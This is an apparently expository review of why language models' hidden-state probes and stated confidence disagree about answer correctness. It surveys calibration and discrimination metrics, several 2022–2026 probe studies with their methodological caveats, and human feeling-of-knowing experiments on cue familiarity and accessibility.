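# Why internal reliability signals and expressed confidence come apart in language models

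## Three ways to read a model's confidence, and how each is scored

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Such models answer many factual questions correctly but also get many wrong, often in the same assured tone. Researchers in machine learning and psychology therefore study the models' confidence by testing whether anything in a model's text, or in the computation behind it, tracks how likely an answer is to be right. They have found that a simple classifier can often use the numbers a model computes while answering to predict that the answer is wrong, even when the text expresses high confidence in it.

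The cause of the gap is unsettled. One explanation comes from experiments on human memory. People's feeling of knowing, the sense that they have an answer before they produce it, rests partly on cues such as how familiar the question sounds. These cues usually accompany knowledge, but they can also occur without it. A model's expressed confidence may have a similar basis. Alternatively, a correct signal may exist inside the model without affecting what it says. The expressed number may also serve some purpose other than reporting accuracy, or confident phrasing may just be a style learned in training. Most of the evidence about what happens inside models comes from open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which are small compared with the leading commercial systems.

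Part of the difficulty is that "confidence" is a name for several different measurements.

### One wrong answer, several readings

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, give an example from Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The question was which UK city first became a European City of Culture, in 1990, and the right answer is Glasgow. The model hedged a little in its reasoning and settled on York, with a confidence of 85 out of 100. A classifier that read the model's internal numbers just before the answer estimated a 66.5 percent chance that the answer would be correct.

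The 85 is *stated confidence*, which any user can get by asking. Xi and colleagues asked for a whole number from 1 to 100. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, asked only for the word "certain" or "uncertain". Either way, the model generates the reply by the same process that produced "York". Stated confidence also tends to be coarse. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, cites a finding by Dai that more than 78 percent of replies on a 0–100 scale fall on three round numbers.

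*Token-probability confidence* comes from a step earlier. Before it writes each token, a model computes a probability for every token it could write next, and researchers can look up the probabilities of the ones it actually wrote. For an answer of $L$ tokens, Cacioli averages their logarithms:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

If the two tokens of an answer have probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, this average corresponds to a confidence of 0.6 per token. Without the division by $L$, long answers would get lower scores just because they are long. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this reading with the question "Is Sting a police officer?", for which a model assigns the wrong answer "yes" a probability of 0.70. A classifier on the model's internal numbers assigns that answer a 0.9 chance of being incorrect.

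The classifier's output is the third reading, the *probe score*. A fourth measure, *answer consistency*, requires only asking the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the sampling, and measuring how concentrated the answers are. If seven replies in ten are "York", the consistency of "York" is 0.7, whether or not York is right.

| Measure | What one records | Who can get it |
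|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A number or phrase the model writes when asked | Any user |
| Token-probability confidence | The probabilities the model gave the tokens of its answer | Customers of a programming interface (API), if the provider returns them; anyone with the model's weights |
| Probe score | A classifier's estimate from the model's internal numbers | Someone with the weights and a set of graded answers |
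| Answer consistency | Agreement among repeated answers | Any user willing to ask many times |

Token probabilities are sometimes available for closed models. Ni and colleagues, for example, got them from two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. But an API that returns only text gives no access to a model's internal numbers.

### Hidden states, probes and steering

A language model passes text through a stack of layers (Qwen3-14B has 40). For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the *hidden state*, which every layer revises. The model turns the final version into probabilities for the next token.

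A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on these lists. They collect a model's answers, grade each one right or wrong, and record the hidden state $h$ at a chosen layer and position. Then they look for weights $w$ and an offset $b$ such that

$$p = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b)$$

comes out high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is a linear probe: $w$ picks out one direction in the space of hidden states, and an answer scores higher the further its hidden state lies along that direction. The language model itself stays as it was. Xi and colleagues trained their probe on 10,000 trivia questions, reading layer 24 of Qwen3-14B at the last token before the answer. If a probe beats chance on questions it was not trained on, the hidden states contain an *internal reliability signal*.

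*Steering* is a way to find out whether a direction has any effect on what the model writes. The researcher adds it to the hidden states during generation and watches the output. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked each question under eleven prompts that called for different levels of confidence, and subtracted the average hidden state behind low stated numbers from the average behind high ones. They then added a multiple $\alpha$ of the resulting direction $\hat v$:

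$$\tilde h = h + \alpha \hat v$$

On trivia questions, Mistral-7B's average stated confidence was 56 percent without steering, 95 percent at $\alpha = 0.75$ and 35 percent at $\alpha = -0.75$. Qwen2.5-7B's average varied less, between 46 and 68 percent. Adding the direction therefore changes stated confidence, but the additions were large. Miao and Ungar scaled $\hat v$ to the length of a typical hidden state, so at $\alpha = 0.75$ the added vector is three quarters of that length. These results don't show how much the direction contributes to stated confidence when the model runs without steering.

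### Calibration and discrimination

Answers given with 85 percent confidence should be wrong about one time in seven, so a single wrong answer can't show that the confidence was too high. Scoring a confidence measure takes many answers, and there are two separate things to score.

*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and the frequency of being right: of the answers given 70 percent, about 70 percent should be correct. The usual summary is *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $b$ by its share of the answers:

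$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b \rvert$$

Zero is perfect. The result depends somewhat on the bins, and researchers draw them differently, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

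The *Brier score* combines the two. It is the average of $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a constant confidence of 50 percent gives a score of 0.25.

Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get six right. Model A assigns 60 percent confidence to every answer. Model B assigns 95 percent to its six right answers and 85 percent to its four wrong ones.

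| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the six right answers | 60% | 95% |
| Confidence in the four wrong answers | 60% | 85% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.37 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.29 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust, because the right and wrong answers in all 24 pairs have the same confidence. Model B is badly overconfident, since it gives 85 percent confidence to answers that are never right, but anyone who noticed the pattern could use it to separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Model A still scores better on both ECE and the Brier score. Cacioli criticizes ECE for the same reason, using a similar pair of imaginary models.

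Poor calibration is also the easier of the two faults to fix from outside the model. A rule that maps 95 to 100 and 85 to 0 would fix Model B, but no such rule can help Model A. Xi and colleagues fitted such a rescaling to Qwen3-14B's stated confidence. On the trivia benchmark used for fitting, ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.013 while AUROC stayed at 0.825. On three other benchmarks, ECE averaged 0.274 after the same rescaling.

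In published results too, how two confidence measures compare can depend on the metric, so a claim that one is better should include the metric. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe and a forecasting model's stated probabilities have almost the same AUROC (0.756 and 0.758), but the probe's ECE is 0.044 and that of the stated probabilities is 0.093. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), several probes and output-based measures are compared, and the one that ranks first by ECE is not the one that ranks first by Brier score.

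A confidence measure can get a high AUROC on a mixed set of questions just by separating easy questions from hard ones, even if it cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, conclude from earlier studies that token probabilities tend to follow accuracy more closely than stated numbers do. Ni and colleagues found the same with four models on questions from Google searches. For Llama 2 7B, a cut-off on token probability agreed with the correctness of the answer 73 percent of the time, against 45 percent for the words "certain" and "uncertain". But that model got only 30 percent of the questions right, so a rule that marked every answer "uncertain" would have agreed 70 percent of the time. ChatGPT gives clearer evidence for token probability, because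 the cut-off agreed 67 percent of the time and the same rule would have agreed only 58 percent. Token probability and stated confidence are only loosely related from question to question, with rank correlations between 0.13 and 0.38.

For models that reason at length before answering, the order can reverse, with stated confidence separating right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities do. Xi and colleagues report that on trivia, Qwen3-14B's token probabilities have an AUROC of 0.636 and its stated numbers 0.825. This is probably because once "York" appears in the reasoning text, writing it as the final answer is close to copying, so the token's probability will be high whether or not York is right.

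### Early evidence, and what a probe can show

The idea that models carry usable information about their own accuracy became widely accepted in 2022. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' probabilities for the letters were well calibrated. Lettered options help because in free text, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" split the probability even though they are the same answer. Further training on human feedback made the calibration worse, but a single rescaling of the probabilities largely restored it.

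For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues had the model write an answer, showed it that answer in a new prompt, and measured the probability it gave to the verdict "True", called P(True). With worked examples in the prompt, P(True) helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Without examples, it was poorly calibrated and stayed near 50 percent.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, the probability that they would answer correctly, which they called P(IK), for "I know". The training target was the share of correct answers among 30 samples, and training adjusted the whole model rather than fitting a probe to an unchanged network. On new trivia questions, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864. A model trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic problems well (0.928) but did poorly on LAMBADA, a test of completing passages from stories (0.606). Its Brier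 score on LAMBADA was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50 percent. Kadavath and colleagues noted that the model might be learning how hard a question is in general, rather than whether it can answer it. When they compared two models of similar ability, each predicted its own successes only somewhat better than the other's.

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) made a stronger claim, that a model needs some record of whether a sentence is false to predict what comes next, since a false statement is more likely to precede a correction. They fed 6,084 true and false statements to two models of about 7 billion parameters each and trained a small neural network on the hidden states to tell which statements were true. When trained on five topics and tested on a sixth, the network averaged 71 percent accuracy for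 one model and 83 percent for the other. Asking one of the models directly whether a statement was true gave at most 56 percent accuracy.

"Lying" suggests that the model has the right answer but writes a different one. Liu and colleagues checked how often something like this happens in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, using three sets of two-choice questions. Linear probes were more accurate than the models' own answers every time, by less than one percentage point in some cases and by about 20 in another. But cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were common in only one of the three sets. Mostly, when the two disagreed, one of them had low confidence. The comparison also favored the probe, which had been trained on many graded examples, while the model answered without such training. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT2-XL similar training, its own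 answers beat the probe by 6.9 and 4.0 points on two sets and lost by 1.7 on the third.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, improved error detection by using a classifier that reads hidden states at the exact tokens of the answer. They found that the classifier generalized only between tasks that require similar skills, which is evidence against a single signal of truth that works for all tasks.

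All of these probe results show that information is present in the hidden states, but none shows that the model uses it to choose its answer or to state its confidence. Researchers found the weights $w$ using graded answers, and the model has neither the weights nor the graded answers.

Hidden states also encode the topic and wording of the question, which both help predict errors, so the information they provide need not be about correctness itself. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built the best predictor they could from the prompt, the answer's text, token probabilities and repeated samples, plus stated confidence on one of their two tasks, recalling cybersecurity identifiers. Adding hidden states raised AUROC by about 0.004 on that task and by about 0.039 on the other, answering multiple-choice questions. In *Geometry of Confabulation and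 Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improve the prediction of correctness over features of the prompt by at most about three percentage points. The paper argues that correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, and that a model can produce the answer without representing that relation.

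## Hidden-state probes that predict errors the stated number misses

To show a gap between a probe and stated confidence, researchers have to test both on the same model and the same kind of answers, not just show that the probe beats chance. Three studies from 2026 tested both, and the gaps they found differ a good deal.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar tested open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with three prompts. One asked the model only to solve a problem. Another asked it only to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident it was that it could solve the problem. A joint prompt asked for the rating and then the solution.

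Their most detailed results come from Qwen2.5-7B before its training as a chat assistant. Using the answer-only prompt, they recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They trained a linear probe on these states to predict the model's empirical accuracy on each question, meaning the share of 50 attempts that were correct. The probe's output correlated with binned empirical accuracy at r = 0.80. On held-out questions, the best such probe explained 55 percent of the variation in accuracy. A probe trained on hidden states from the confidence-only prompt explained 85 percent of the variation in the model's stated confidence.

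Hidden states therefore predicted both quantities well, but the two probes relied on different directions. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For these probes, the cosine stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has good information about its own accuracy but fails to report it, and they built a correction that steers the stated number toward the accuracy probe's estimate.

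Miao and Ungar also compared simpler directions. They computed a confidence direction by subtracting the average hidden state on questions with low ratings from the average on questions with high ratings, and did the same for accuracy. Under the confidence-only prompt, the cosine between the two directions rose to +0.26 at layer 21. Under the joint prompt, it was negative at every layer, reaching −0.63 at layer 15. They call this "reasoning contamination". They hypothesize that the effort of working on a hard problem leaves traces in the hidden states that the model treats as engagement, which raises its stated confidence on the problems it is likely to get wrong.

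The change of sign is large, but reasoning probably did not cause it. The hidden states come from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any of its solution, so the two conditions differed only in their instructions. Directions made from averages also pick up anything else that differs between the two groups of questions, such as length or topic. If longer problems got higher ratings under the joint prompt and also had lower accuracy, the cosine would be negative even if solving and rating did not interfere. Comparing the ratings themselves, under both prompts, with the model's accuracy would be a more direct test.

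### What the angle between two probes can show

A cosine near zero is also weaker evidence than it looks. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. The hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.017, and about 98 percent of random pairs would have a cosine between −0.04 and 0.04.

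Even two probes for the same quantity could be nearly at right angles. With thousands of dimensions, many sets of weights predict about equally well, and training on a different sample of questions can produce a different set. In this comparison, the prompts differed too. A useful baseline for the cosine of 0.04 would be the cosine between two accuracy probes trained on separate halves of the questions, or under two different prompts. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) avoids the mismatch in prompts by training both kinds of probe on the same hidden states from 3,000 trivia questions.

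A further problem is that the angle between two directions does not determine whether the readings along them agree. For probe directions $w_a$ (accuracy) and $w_c$ (confidence), the correlation between the two readings across questions is

$$r = \frac{w_a^{\top}\Sigma\, w_c}{\sqrt{(w_a^{\top}\Sigma\, w_a)(w_c^{\top}\Sigma\, w_c)}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how their entries vary together. The correlation is guaranteed to equal the cosine only if the hidden states vary equally in all directions. Suppose a hidden state had just two entries, and both rose with how well known the subject of the question was, so that they correlated at 0.9. A probe that read only the first entry and a probe that read only the second would be exactly at right angles, and their readings would still correlate at 0.9. Real hidden states are also far from varying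 equally: in Miao and Ungar's data, 200 dimensions account for more than 96 percent of the variation.

Miao and Ungar anticipated part of this objection. In an appendix, they used one shared set of hidden states to look for ten directions that predict accuracy and ten that predict confidence. They then took the top five from each set and searched for the combinations whose readings correlated most strongly. The highest correlation at any layer was 0.40, and at most layers it was between 0.23 and 0.36. When they removed all the accuracy directions, the confidence probe kept 96 to 99 percent of its explanatory power. When they removed all the confidence directions, the accuracy probe kept 72 to 96 percent, depending on the layer. This is better evidence of separation than the cosine, although at some layers the accuracy probe lost more than a quarter of its explanatory power.

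The most useful number would be the question-by-question correlation between the probe score and the model's stated confidence. If the correlation is high, the two mostly carry the same information, and any difference in calibration is a matter of scale. If it is low and both predict correctness, combining them should work better than either alone. If it is low and only the probe predicts correctness, the stated number must depend mainly on something else.

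*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports a correlation of only 0.086 between stated confidence and probe scores. The study tested five Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters on factual and mathematical questions. The result is hard to interpret, partly because the probe predicted answer consistency rather than correctness. Stated confidence was also unstable. When the models were asked for it in three different formats, the correlations between formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. Such weak agreement between formats limits how closely stated confidence can correlate with any probe.

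Ghosh and colleagues also show how easily a correlation of this kind can mislead. When they rescaled both measures separately for each combination of model and benchmark, the overall correlation rose to 0.83. Most of the rise came from differences in difficulty, because after rescaling, both measures are high where a model does well and low where it does badly. The higher correlation is therefore little evidence that the two measures agree on individual questions.

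Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, give indirect evidence that stated confidence and hidden-state probes draw on some of the same information. Their main model, Gemma 3 27B, answered trivia questions, stated its confidence and then judged whether each answer was correct. Among its wrong answers, stated confidence predicted which ones the model would reject, with an AUROC of 0.737. A probe trained on hidden states from just after the answer predicted the same judgment with an AUROC of 0.958. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that stated confidence reflects part of a richer internal signal. The evidence is indirect because the probe was trained to predict the model's judgment of its answers, not whether they were correct.

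### Forecasts with the right order and the wrong scale

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, published in July 2026 by researchers at the companies Goodfire and Eternis, studies Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model that Eternis trained to predict news events. A typical question asked where a rapper charged with a terror offence would have his first court hearing. The model had a strong incentive to state honest probabilities, because the prompt included an instruction to maximize the Brier score that would determine its reward.

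The researchers collected ten forecasts on each of 302 questions. Stated probabilities below 0.5 were nearly calibrated, but those above 0.5 were too high. Forecasts stated at 0.75 were right 44 percent of the time, and those stated at 0.93 were right 70 percent. The probe's estimates stayed close to the actual frequencies, so its expected calibration error (ECE) was less than half that of the stated probabilities. Its advantage was proportionally smaller on questions from other sources. On sports questions, the probe's ECE was 0.064, compared with 0.089 for the stated probabilities. On one set of Al Jazeera news questions, it was 0.140, compared with 0.178. The researchers chose the probe's layer and design after scoring hundreds of combinations on the same 302 questions, so the results on those questions may slightly overstate how well it performs.

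The AUROCs were almost equal, so the stated probabilities ranked the forecasts about as well as the probe did, but their scale was wrong. A user with a record of past forecasts could correct much of this error without looking inside the model, by reading "0.93" as 0.70.

Two general-purpose models showed a larger gap. The probe's ECE was 0.054 for GLM-4.7-Flash and 0.102 for GLM-4.5-Air, compared with 0.287 and 0.255 for stated confidence. The probe's AUROC was also higher by about 0.1 for each model. But the models often drafted an answer or a probability partway through their reasoning, where the probe could detect it. When the researchers removed those cases, the AUROC advantage remained for GLM-4.5-Air (0.110) but fell to 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

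The researchers also removed a news article from the prompt or inserted a misleading one, in 1,792 cases altogether, and recorded how far the stated probability and the probe's estimate shifted. The two shifts correlated at 0.64 and were in the same direction 84 percent of the time. Part of this agreement may come from the model's written reasoning, since the probe uses the hidden states behind that text and the stated probability follows from it.

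### Planted mistakes in arithmetic

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) studies errors that come from earlier in a conversation. The researchers gave two- to four-step arithmetic problems to models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and filled in the earlier steps as though the model had answered them. In some versions they replaced one of those answers with a wrong one, for example by adding 3 and 3 instead of multiplying them, and carried the mistake through the later steps.

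Goel and colleagues trained a linear probe that distinguished corrupted conversations from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model. When they trained it on four kinds of mistake and tested it on a fifth, the AUROC stayed above 0.91. But in their standard mode, none of the models hedged in any of its 258 responses. When asked for a confidence score, they almost always chose the top or bottom of the scale, and answers with top scores were wrong about as often as answers with bottom scores.

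Goel and colleagues take this to mean that stated confidence works as a yes-or-no check on whether the output looks plausible rather than a graded judgment of the steps behind it. The results fit that reading, but the equal error rates show only that the scores were uninformative. Testing whether plausibility drives the scores would require varying how plausible the answers look.

The probe also did not predict which final answers would be wrong. Among corrupted conversations, its AUROC for that was between 0.47 and 0.53, which is chance. In standard mode, the models solved only 23 to 31 percent of the problems even with clean steps, and corrupting a step lowered that by at most eight percentage points, so a well-calibrated confidence score would have been low either way. When Goel and colleagues had the models redo the corrupted step, the probe flagged 32 to 39 percent of cases, down from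 96 to 100 percent, but accuracy did not improve.

The probe may not need much of the model's computation either. In Qwen2.5-3B, a probe reached an AUROC of about 0.91 on the average of the token embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that the model looks up for each token before its first layer. Much of the difference between clean and corrupted conversations must therefore be in the digits and words themselves. The models' answers left out something that a probe could find in their context, but the experiment is poor evidence that the models had useful information about their own accuracy.

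### Whether the comparison is fair

A probe is trained on thousands of graded answers, while the model that states its confidence usually gets no feedback on the same benchmark. This difference matters most for calibration. Qwen3-14B gets about 73 percent of trivia questions right, so a probe that learned only that rate and predicted 73 percent every time would have an expected calibration error (ECE) close to zero.

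One remedy is to rescale the stated number using graded answers, which the probe is also trained on. When Xi and colleagues did this on trivia, the probe's advantage disappeared, and the rescaled number had an ECE slightly below the probe's 0.015. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, the Brier scores of four output-based measures ranged from 0.222 to 0.663 before rescaling and from 0.187 to 0.198 after it, while the best probe scored 0.184. The forecasting researchers ran a similar test on competition mathematics, using a version of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to state calibrated confidence. Rescaled stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), but the probe was better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

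But rescaling doesn't remove the whole gap. Xi and colleagues also applied their trivia probe, unchanged, to three other sets of factual questions, of which Qwen3-14B answered only 7 to 44 percent correctly. The probe's ECE was between 0.014 and 0.078, while the ECE of the rescaled stated number averaged 0.274. They also fitted a classifier to the stated number, token probability, the length of the reasoning and signs of hesitation in the text, and its ECE averaged 0.332. A probe that had learned only the success rate on trivia would have been just as poorly calibrated on these questions.

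Another remedy is to compare stated confidence with a measure that needs no graded answers. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared it with token-probability confidence in two small models that identify food in photographs. On clear photos, Qwen2-VL-2B's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.92, while its stated confidence hardly varied and had an AUROC of 0.49. But the model got 99 of the 100 photos right, so both figures depend on a single mistake. On very dark photos it got 78 wrong, and stated confidence did no worse than token probability (0.68 against 0.62, with wide margins of error).

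A probe trained on graded answers may also learn more about the questions than about the model. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, the AUROC fell to 0.650 when the probe had to rank right and wrong answers to the same question. When Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong option on a multiple-choice question regardless of the order of the options, the probe still gave that answer an average score of 0.67. So the probe mostly catches questions the model is unsure of and tends to miss consistent mistakes. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports somewhat more encouraging results for models that run their layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, hidden states add little beyond question difficulty for comparing answers across questions, but they still help distinguish between two answers to the same question.

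Probes may have little advantage over simple baselines. For factual questions, Ghosh and colleagues trained a classifier only on the words of the question, and in 9 of 11 cases it matched or beat a probe at the first layer where the probe became informative. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) compares a probe with a classifier fitted to the entropy of the model's output (how widely it spreads its probability over possible tokens) at predicting which physics problems would lead a model into a tempting shortcut. The probe's AUROC was 0.033 higher, but the confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to 0.141, which includes zero. The paper recommends fitted baselines of this kind as the default comparison, because probes look much stronger against random directions or surface features of the text.

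Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, used a stricter control. They used the hidden states of one model to predict whether a different model would answer the same question correctly. With three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, this worked about as well as using the model's own hidden states in most comparisons. But the models succeeded and failed together on about 80 percent of factual questions, which could hide any information found only in a model's own hidden states. They therefore also looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5 percent for factual questions and none for mathematics.

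## How people judge what they know: experiments on cue familiarity

Much of what a probe detects may reflect the question rather than the particular model. Psychologists have faced a similar problem with people since the 1960s. People who can't recall a name may still feel sure they know it, and they are right more often than chance. They may have some access to the stored name, or they may be responding to features that questions they can answer tend to share, such as familiar words.

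### Direct access or inference from cues

Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, asked people to recall answers. When they couldn't recall one, they judged whether they would recognize it, and Hart then tested their recognition. In two small experiments, with 22 and 16 participants, these judgments predicted fairly accurately which answers people recognized. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) found that feelings of knowing also predict how well people relearn answers, and that the stronger the feeling, the longer people search before giving up.

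Hart proposed that memory has a monitor that detects whether an item is stored without retrieving it. This is the *direct-access* account. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares such a monitor to the directory on a computer disk, where one can check whether a file exists without opening it. A monitor like this would save people from searching for things they never learned.

Alternatively, people may infer from cues whether they know something, often without noticing. Researchers have studied two cues the most. *Cue familiarity* is how familiar the terms of the question are. *Accessibility* is how much information, correct or not, comes to mind as a person searches for an answer.

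The direct-access and cue-familiarity accounts both predict that feelings of knowing are accurate, so showing that they are can't tell us which account is right. A better test is to change only one of two things that normally go together, either by making a question more familiar without teaching its answer or by strengthening memory for the answer without making the question more familiar. If people have direct access to what they have stored, only the strength of the answer should affect their feeling of knowing.

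### Choosing to recall or to calculate

Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, ran such a test with two-digit arithmetic problems like 23 × 27. Hardly anyone knows the answers to these by heart, but people start to remember them after enough repetitions. Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997), in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, explain that participants had 850 milliseconds after a problem appeared to choose between recalling the answer and calculating it. This deadline was meant to make them choose before they could retrieve the answer. They then had 1.4 seconds to begin answering if they chose to recall, or 20 seconds if they chose to calculate. Correct recall within the time limit earned by far the most.

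People could usually recall the answer when they said they could, and usually couldn't when they chose to calculate. But Reder and Ritter had separately varied how often people saw whole problems and how often they saw the parts, and exposure to the parts predicted the choice better than knowledge of the answer did. The strongest evidence came from old problems with a new operator, such as 25 × 39 for someone who had practiced 25 + 39. People didn't know the answers to these, but they chose to recall as often as they did for the problems they had practiced.

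This result doesn't rule out that people mistook the new problem for the old one and started to recall the old answer. Their choice would then still depend on partly recalling an answer, though the wrong one. Schunn and colleagues tested this possibility by showing some problems repeatedly while usually not letting people answer them.

The 25 participants worked on multiplication and on an invented operation, written #. For two-digit numbers *ab* and *cd*, the result of *ab* # *cd* is the last two digits of 3(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*), so 52 # 34 is 44. A quarter of the trials used special problems. On five of every seven appearances of each, the screen went blank as soon as the participant chose to recall or calculate, so the problems became familiar but their answers mostly did not. Participants knew the answers to special problems in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 25.9 percent for ordinary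 problems.

The more often people had seen a special problem, the more likely they were to choose recall. If the choice depended on retrieving part of some answer, right or wrong, the times they saw a problem without answering it should have had no effect. Once the researchers controlled for the total time a person had spent on a problem, special and ordinary problems no longer differed. The experiment does not fully separate seeing a problem from answering it, because people answered the special problems two times in seven. But the number of times a person had judged a problem did not predict how quickly that person later answered it, though it should have if each judgment involved retrieving part of the answer.

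Schunn and colleagues also built a computational model of the choice. It is a network in which each number, operator, whole problem and answer is a node. Links run from the numbers and the operator to the problem, and from the problem to its answer. Each node has a long-term strength

$$B = c\sum_i t_i^{-d}$$

where $t_i$ is the time since the $i$th exposure, and $c$ and $d$ are constants. Strength therefore grows with every exposure and fades with time, quickly at first and then slowly. Reading a problem also sends a short burst of activation along the links. After each trial, a node's activation $A$ falls back toward $B$ by 80 percent of the difference, so a node with a strength of 20 and an activation of 60 drops to 28.

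In the model, the choice depends on the activation of the problem's node, not the answer's. This explains the effect of switching operators, because 25 and 39 both send activation to the node for 25 + 39 whichever operator is on the screen. It also gives a reason for judging before searching, since the problem's node is one link closer to the question than the answer's node.

### Familiar cues and stronger answers

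In *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments* (Schwartz and Metcalfe, 1992), people learned pairs of words, a cue and a target, and later tried to recall the target from the cue. Half of the cues had also appeared in a task where people rated words for pleasantness. This earlier exposure, called priming, makes a cue more familiar but gives no information about its target. For some pairs, people produced the target themselves instead of reading it, which usually makes a word easier to remember.

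Producing the targets raised recall but did not change people's feelings of knowing. Priming the cues did raise those feelings, without changing recall. If people judged what they know by directly accessing the target in memory, one would expect producing the targets to raise feelings of knowing and priming the cues to have no effect on them.

The effect of priming is the better evidence of the two. People judged only targets they had failed to recall, and they recall more of the strong targets when they have produced the targets themselves. The targets they still can't recall may then be no stronger than the unrecalled targets they had only read. If so, even a monitor with direct access would show no difference. Another experiment in the same paper, which used general-knowledge questions and primed people after their first attempt at recall, had a less clear result. Priming either the cue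 or the target raised the judgments.

*The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) summarizes a 1993 experiment by Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim that used interference between lists. People learned two lists of word pairs, one after the other. In an A-B, A-D design, the second list pairs the old cues with new targets, while in an A-B, C-D design, both the cues and the targets are new.

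The A-B, A-D design pairs old cues with new targets, which are usually harder to remember because the earlier targets interfere. The feeling of knowing was stronger in this design, although it should have been weaker if it followed the strength of the target. Repeating the targets from the first list did not raise the feeling of knowing.

All these designs require only control over what a person reads beforehand, and researchers have since adapted the idea for language models. But Koriat and Levy-Sadot point out that in one of the 1993 experiments, priming the cues also led people to give more answers, both right and wrong. So a familiar cue may raise the feeling of knowing directly or by bringing more to mind.

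### What comes to mind, right or wrong

When people search for an answer they can't find, they still come up with fragments of it, related words, or a memory of where they learned it. According to Koriat's accessibility account, the more of this material there is and the more easily it comes, the stronger the feeling of knowing. People have no separate way to check whether the material is correct, so wrong fragments should strengthen the feeling as well.

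Earlier experiments could not test this. In a 1973 experiment by Blake, people memorized three letters. When they had recalled none of the letters, they said in 32 percent of cases that they would recognize them, and this rose to 73 percent when they had recalled two. But Blake made everyone report three letters, guessing where necessary, and counted only the correct ones. The rise could therefore mean that people knew which of their letters were right.

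Koriat used four-letter strings, such as TLBN, and let people report only as many letters as they thought they remembered. According to the later summary by Koriat and Levy-Sadot, feelings of knowing rose with the number of both correct and wrong letters reported. For the same number of letters, the feeling was stronger if people had started to answer sooner.

The experiment also directly measured how much people knew beyond the letters that came to mind, using *gamma*, a correlation for rankings. Among all pairs of a recognized and an unrecognized item that got different judgments, gamma is the share in which the recognized item ranked higher minus the share in which it ranked lower. A gamma of 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The gamma between feelings of knowing and later recognition averaged 0.55. A plain count of the letters each person had reported, right or wrong, predicted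 recognition at least as well, with an average gamma of 0.58.

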